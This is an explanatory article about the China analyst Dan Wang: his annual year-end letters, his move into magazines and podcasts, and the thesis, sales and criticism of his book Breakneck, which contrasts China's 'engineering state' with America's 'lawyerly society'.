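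The change is mostly in his view of China, and Wang had given some of the reasons nine months earlier, in his 2025 letter. He still expected Chinese companies to overrun most advanced industries, but he didn't think this would make the country a broad success. Young people were struggling to find jobs, Xi had removed a dozen generals, and the party was tightening its control over business. He also complained that Xi's policies were cutting Chinese people off from the rest of the world, which is close to what "provincial" suggests.

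He was already hopeful about America, despite many complaints. He noted that the country had lost about 65,000 manufacturing jobs since Trump imposed tariffs in April 2025, and he called an immigration raid on Korean engineers at a battery plant in Georgia one of the administration's biggest blunders. But he thought American problems were easier to fix than Chinese ones, and that ambitious people still wanted to move to the United States.

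He was "much more gloomy" about Europe. He had spent most of that summer in Copenhagen, where he admired the quality of life and watched the share price of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, collapse under competition from an American rival. He concluded that Europe was losing to China in manufacturing and to America in services. He did not think any lead between America and China would be permanent, because he expected whichever country fell too far behind to work harder to catch up.

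## How did he become widely read?

While Wang was writing private notes for Gavekal's clients, he also published a long essay on his website at the end of each year, free for anyone to read. He wrote one of these annual letters for every year from 2017 to 2023, skipped 2024, and wrote another for 2025. New Books Network's *Dan Wang, "Breakneck"* suggests that he is best known for them.

### The annual letters

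Wang's letters usually have a main essay about China, followed by sections on books, music, food or travel. The 2020 essay was about the Communist Party's need to inspire people through political campaigns. The 2022 letter begins in the mountains of Yunnan, which Wang recommends as a hiding place from the state. His *2023 letter* begins on a walk through northern Thailand, with a description of how an elephant's trunk feels, then turns to the young Chinese who were leaving their country and to *rùn*, a word they had begun to use for wanting to get out. The Browser's *Letter Requiem*, which recommended that letter to subscribers in January 2024, gave its length as 8,700 words. The 2021 letter is much longer, and the essay-collecting site replaypub estimates that it takes about an hour to read.

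Wang wrote the letters in the last ten days of December, and by 2021 he was tired of working hardest when everyone else was relaxing. He told readers that year that he would write "not more than one or two" others, but he has since written three. He skipped the 2024 letter, and that Christmas he was in Vietnam submitting the manuscript of *Breakneck*. After the book came out, he found that he most looked forward to writing another letter. Before he publishes one, he retypes the whole draft into a blank document beside it on his screen, as he did with *New Yorker* articles when he was a student.

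### Inside the 2021 letter

The 2021 letter was the last he wrote before the Shanghai lockdown. It starts with China's three "megaregions", the clusters of cities around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen that the government expects to drive growth. Wang had lived in all three, if Hong Kong counts as part of Shenzhen's. He thinks everything that can go wrong in urban design has gone wrong in Beijing, where the boulevards suit army parades better than pedestrians. He finds Shanghai the most pleasant to live in, and Shenzhen the most dynamic but rather boring. A gallery artist in Shenzhen complained that buyers asked only what a picture would cost in five years.

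He then uses the cities to explain the country, admitting that he exaggerates their differences. He associates Beijing with ideology and control, and Shanghai and Shenzhen with commerce. He traces both the campaign against internet companies and what he sees as the stunting of Chinese culture to Beijing. By his count, China had produced only two cultural works in four decades that attracted the rest of the world, the *Three-Body Problem* novels and TikTok, and TikTok was partly American.

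Wang sees steady improvement on the commercial side, and one of his measures is chain restaurants. Cooking a dish equally well in branches all over a country is hard, so he takes the decent sauerkraut fish at Chinese chains as a sign that managers have become more capable. This is a clever indicator, and readers can check it by eating at the chains, but Wang doesn't count anything or make comparisons with other countries.

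The essay ends with the United States, which Wang thinks struggles to reform and tends to harm itself. He was unsure whether the American and Chinese economies would separate. American exports to China were about $200 billion a year, but American companies sold some $600 billion of goods and services inside China, and few wanted to give up those sales.

He then turns from China to Italian opera, arguing at great length that *Così fan tutte* is better than Mozart's other two Italian comedies. He says this claim has drawn as much ridicule as anything he has written. He next discusses books and describes cycling 600 kilometres from Guiyang to Chongqing a year after he learned to ride a bicycle. He crashed at about 50 kilometres an hour, split his helmet, went to a county emergency room and rode another 80 kilometres that day.

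Some of these later parts relate to his work. One of the books describes how American scientists searched German industrial laboratories after the Second World War and sent home huge quantities of documents, most of them useless. Wang takes this as support for his idea of process knowledge. On the cycling trip, he most liked the high bridges of Guizhou province, which reappear in *Breakneck*.

Wang's best forecast comes near the end of his 2021 letter. Writing on December 31, he guessed that China could not contain the omicron variant of Covid but would try anyway, with lockdowns "far more severe than anything it has done to this point". He wondered whether he should spend the first half of 2022 in America. Shanghai locked down three months later. Readers who stopped early got a rosier picture, because in the opening essay he had praised Shanghai as the least restrictive city in the country.

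Most of what Wang wrote in his annual letters would have been of little use to an investor. He separated his essays from his job on his website, where he said that his work was to figure out China's technological capabilities and that the site was for "personal essays". Unlike his notes for Gavekal's clients, the letters came out once a year, covered whatever had been on his mind, and didn't have to inform anyone's decisions. He could also be funnier in them and ruder about governments.

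But he drew on what he learned at work, including what multinationals told him about their sales in China. He also kept an analyst's dislike of people who describe a problem and refuse to reach a conclusion. In the 2021 letter he admires Andrew Marshall, who spent four decades assessing Soviet and other foreign military power for the Pentagon. Marshall's reports gave a diagnosis but no policy advice. Wang draws the lesson that the "point of every exercise must be to produce a judgment".

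### From a website to magazines and podcasts

Other writers with large audiences shared the letters. Tyler Cowen linked to the 2019 letter in *The Dan Wang year-end letter*, a January 2020 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote "Always recommended" and complained only that Wang had left out music.

Wang began writing more for magazines soon afterwards. In April 2020 he wrote for *New York Magazine* about China, when the country seemed to have beaten the coronavirus. In July 2021 he made his argument that American sanctions would help Chinese suppliers in *Foreign Affairs*. That December, in *The Atlantic*, he criticised the American government for prosecuting scientists, usually over fairly minor matters of research integrity. By January 2022 he was also an occasional contributor to Bloomberg Opinion. Penguin, his British publisher, says he has also written for *The New York Times*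 and the *Financial Times*.

He became a regular podcast guest at about the same time. He first discussed an annual letter on Sinica, Kaiser Kuo's podcast about China, in early 2021, and returned a year later. He also appeared twice in 2021 on Odd Lots, Bloomberg's podcast about markets, and twice on Stratechery, Ben Thompson's publication about the technology business. In June he talked with the journalist James Fallows at the annual conference of Stripe, the payments company. He also spoke to the boards of two listed companies. So by the end of 2021, four years before he published a book, his audience included investors, technology executives and China specialists.

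The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls Wang "one of the most cited voices" on China's technological rise, much as his institutional biography does, but gives no count of citations. The opinions of others in the field are more useful evidence of his influence. Kuo, introducing him in January 2022, told listeners to The China Project that Wang had every quality he looked for in a China analyst. The notes to that episode, Sinica Podcast's *Dan Wang on China in 2021*, call Wang's letters "something of an institution" and "always contentious". Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book Review* of *Breakneck*, ranks the letters among the best writing about China in English.

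Kuo was introducing a guest, though, and Smith is a friend who had encouraged Wang to move to China. The blogger Justin Duke had no such reason to be kind, and he concluded that *Breakneck* was "not a good book". But when he went back to the early letters while reviewing it, he found that they had "aged like wine" and told his readers to set aside an afternoon for them.

### The thesis of *Breakneck*

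*Breakneck* came out on August 26, 2025. Wang begins with his view that no two peoples are more alike than Americans and Chinese, since both are pragmatic, materialistic and fond of enormous projects. He sees the difference in who governs them. In the extract published by China Books Review (2025), he describes an American elite of mostly lawyers, who excel at obstruction, and a Chinese elite of mostly engineers, who excel at construction. He therefore calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society".

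His main example of construction is Guizhou, the province he had cycled through, which was remote and fairly poor until recently. According to figures from the book quoted by Econlib, Guizhou has 45 of the world's 100 highest bridges, 11 airports with three more on the way, 5,000 miles of expressway and about 1,000 miles of high-speed track.

Wang argues that the harm comes from leaders who plan a population the way they would plan a bridge. He had already written in 2021 that China "moves fast and breaks people". One of his two main examples is the one-child policy, which from about 1980 until 2015 limited most urban couples and many rural ones to a single child. Officials enforced it with forced abortions and sterilisations. Wang calls this "rural terrorism", as Stephen Grenville, an economist at the Lowy Institute, notes in a survey of the book's critics. The other example is the Covid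 lockdowns.

Wang does not want America to become China. Lawyers protect people from this kind of treatment, and he says he prefers to live in the United States because of its pluralism. According to Sisson's (2026) review in the IMF's magazine, Wang hopes each country will borrow something from the other. He expects more from the Americans, who would enjoy the results of building more, than from the Chinese Communist Party, which he thinks won't tolerate pluralism or individual rights.

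Wang also uses the contrast to explain current events. In his announcement of the book, he describes the trade war as a contest between the United States, which levies tariffs and designs ever more elaborate sanctions, and China, which builds better cars and bigger power plants. This makes the idea easy to remember and apply, though it leaves out the American companies that design the best chips and AI models.

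### Sales, podcasts and a prize

The book reached number three on the *New York Times* bestseller list. By the end of 2025, it was being translated into 17 languages, and Wang thought he had been on more than 70 podcasts, including six on one day in October. These are his own figures, and he says he never counted the podcasts. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The New Yorker*, NPR and the *Financial Times* named the book one of the best of the year.

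Wang doubts that the podcasts sold many copies of the book. He credits television and radio, saying that people bought it after seeing him on CNN or hearing him on NPR, and he suspects that older audiences have more time and money. Podcasts and social media got younger people talking about it. The book also sold well in Britain, which surprised him until he decided that every problem of the lawyerly society is worse there. He had hoped to reach a lawyer in Indiana or Ohio, and was pleased to hear from readers who had never been to China and now wanted to go.

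*Breakneck* was longlisted for the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year and then became a finalist, so both descriptions on Wang's pages are correct. Kirkus Reviews reported that the longlist had 16 titles. Roush (2025), in *FT names shortlist for Business Book of the Year*, reported that the judges cut the list to six on September 24, 2025, and that the newspaper's editor called these "finalists". The winner was due to be announced on December 3. Wang still called the book a finalist in his letter that Christmas, so it presumably did not win.

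Wang gives four reasons for the book's success, in descending order of importance:

1. **Timing.** China was in the news all year because of the trade war and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The book also came out five months after *Abundance*, in which Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that American government has made it too hard to build.
2. **The framing.** Lawyers and engineers made a catchy pair, and readers began to wonder what to call India or Britain.
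3. **The letters.** People already knew his work from them.
4. **The contents of the book.**

The last is partly a joke at his own expense, but there is good evidence for the first. Somers's *Financial Times Business Book of the Year Shortlist* (2025) lists *Abundance*, a book about Huawei and a book about economic warfare among the other finalists. The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* reports that Smith called *Breakneck* a "companion volume" to *Abundance* in June, two months before *Breakneck* came out, and that The Sling's reviewer read it because of the fight among Democrats over *Abundance*. In Sinica Podcast's *The Engineering State and the Lawyerly Society* (2025), which appeared five days before publication, Kuo described *Breakneck* as one of the year's most talked-about books. The letters must have helped, since few people outside the press could have read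 the book yet.

### Do engineers and lawyers explain the difference?

The most damaging criticism came a day after publication. Jonathon Sine, who studies the Chinese political elite, wanted data on engineers and lawyers and supplied it in *Litigation Nation, Engineering Empire*. In passages that Duke quotes, Sine reports that 70% of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, had engineering degrees in 2002. The share fell to 20% by 2017 and was 33% in 2022. Wang describes the recent rise but leaves out the much larger fall. In the US Congress, the share of lawyers has dropped over several decades to 34%.

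These figures fit the thesis poorly. China built the world's largest high-speed rail network while engineers were disappearing from the Politburo, and America found it harder to build things as lawyers became less common in Congress. Wu (2025), writing in the *Made in China Journal*, likewise thinks the label suits the leaders of the 1990s better than today's, and calls the whole contrast "conceptually thin and empirically fragile". Wang thanked Sine for the data and did not dispute it.

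*Breakneck* has no charts. *Learn to Love Engineers*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, defends this on the grounds that graphs tie a book to the time it was written. That may be so, but Wang would have had to deal with the problem if he had included even one graph of the Politburo.

Smith objects that lawyers have run America for most of its history, including when it built the railroads, the interstate highways and Franklin Roosevelt's public works. Law graduates have also traditionally staffed Japan's bureaucracy, and Japan has invested far more heavily than the United States. He suspects that countries build a great deal while they are poor, because they need everything, and turn to rules and procedures as they get rich. Sine thinks instead that China's leaders like to plan because they are Leninists, and that this is also why so many Chinese study engineering.

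If Smith is right, China will grow more lawyerly too, and putting a few engineers in Congress won't do much for America. Wang told UnHerd that he saw no reason the United States could not gradually raise the share of engineers or economists at the top of its government. In the book he says only that he means to be "inventive and even playful" with his terms, which is a reasonable way to start a conversation but makes the theory hard to refute. The contrast works better as a description of how the two governments behave than as an explanation of why they behave that way.

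### Is China worth copying?

Other critics doubted that America had much to learn. Grenville thinks Wang's best opponent is Cowen, who interviewed him near the end of the book tour. Cowen considers America's infrastructure problems minor, since most people live contentedly in suburbs with cars and fly for longer trips, and he expects the country's lead in AI to be decisive. Wang answers that a country which can't make enough things is too vulnerable, as China showed when it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Both can be right, because Cowen is arguing about how well Americans live and Wang about what might happen to them in a crisis.

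Several of the remaining criticisms come from reviewers Wang discusses in his 2025 letter. Charles Yang noted that the book has few policy suggestions, though he saw that Wang was trying to change how the governing class thinks. Yang called it an incitement to "tractable mimetic competition", a playful reference to René Girard's theory of imitation, which Wang wrote about when he was starting out. Wang seems content with this description. It fits his admiration for Andrew Marshall, who left the recommendations to others. But in the letter Wang goes a little further than the book's critics give him credit for, listing infrastructure, foreign investment, subsidies and clusters of related industries as the parts of a Chinese "playbook" that America could study.

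Jen-Kuan Wang argued that Taiwan and the rest of Northeast Asia are better models because they show how to survive "China shocks", the floods of Chinese exports that put foreign factories out of business. Dan Wang welcomed the argument and did not dispute it. In 2021 he had himself praised Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for combining economic growth with culture that foreigners love.

The only commentary that annoyed him was "Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise", by the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang. He objected that he had never advocated lawless state capitalism. He also complained that they mention *Breakneck* only at the start, and he suspects they didn't read it. Four years earlier he had recommended Zhang's work on Chinese regulation in a footnote. His irritation is understandable, because half of the book is about what happens to people when nothing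 restrains the state.

Wu raises a stronger version of this worry, saying that Wang largely evades the hard problem of how a government can move fast and remain accountable. The lawsuits and reviews that delay a railway often also let families contest the loss of their homes. Wang hopes Americans will keep their rights and build more, but that hope doesn't help a legislator decide which of those procedures to give up.
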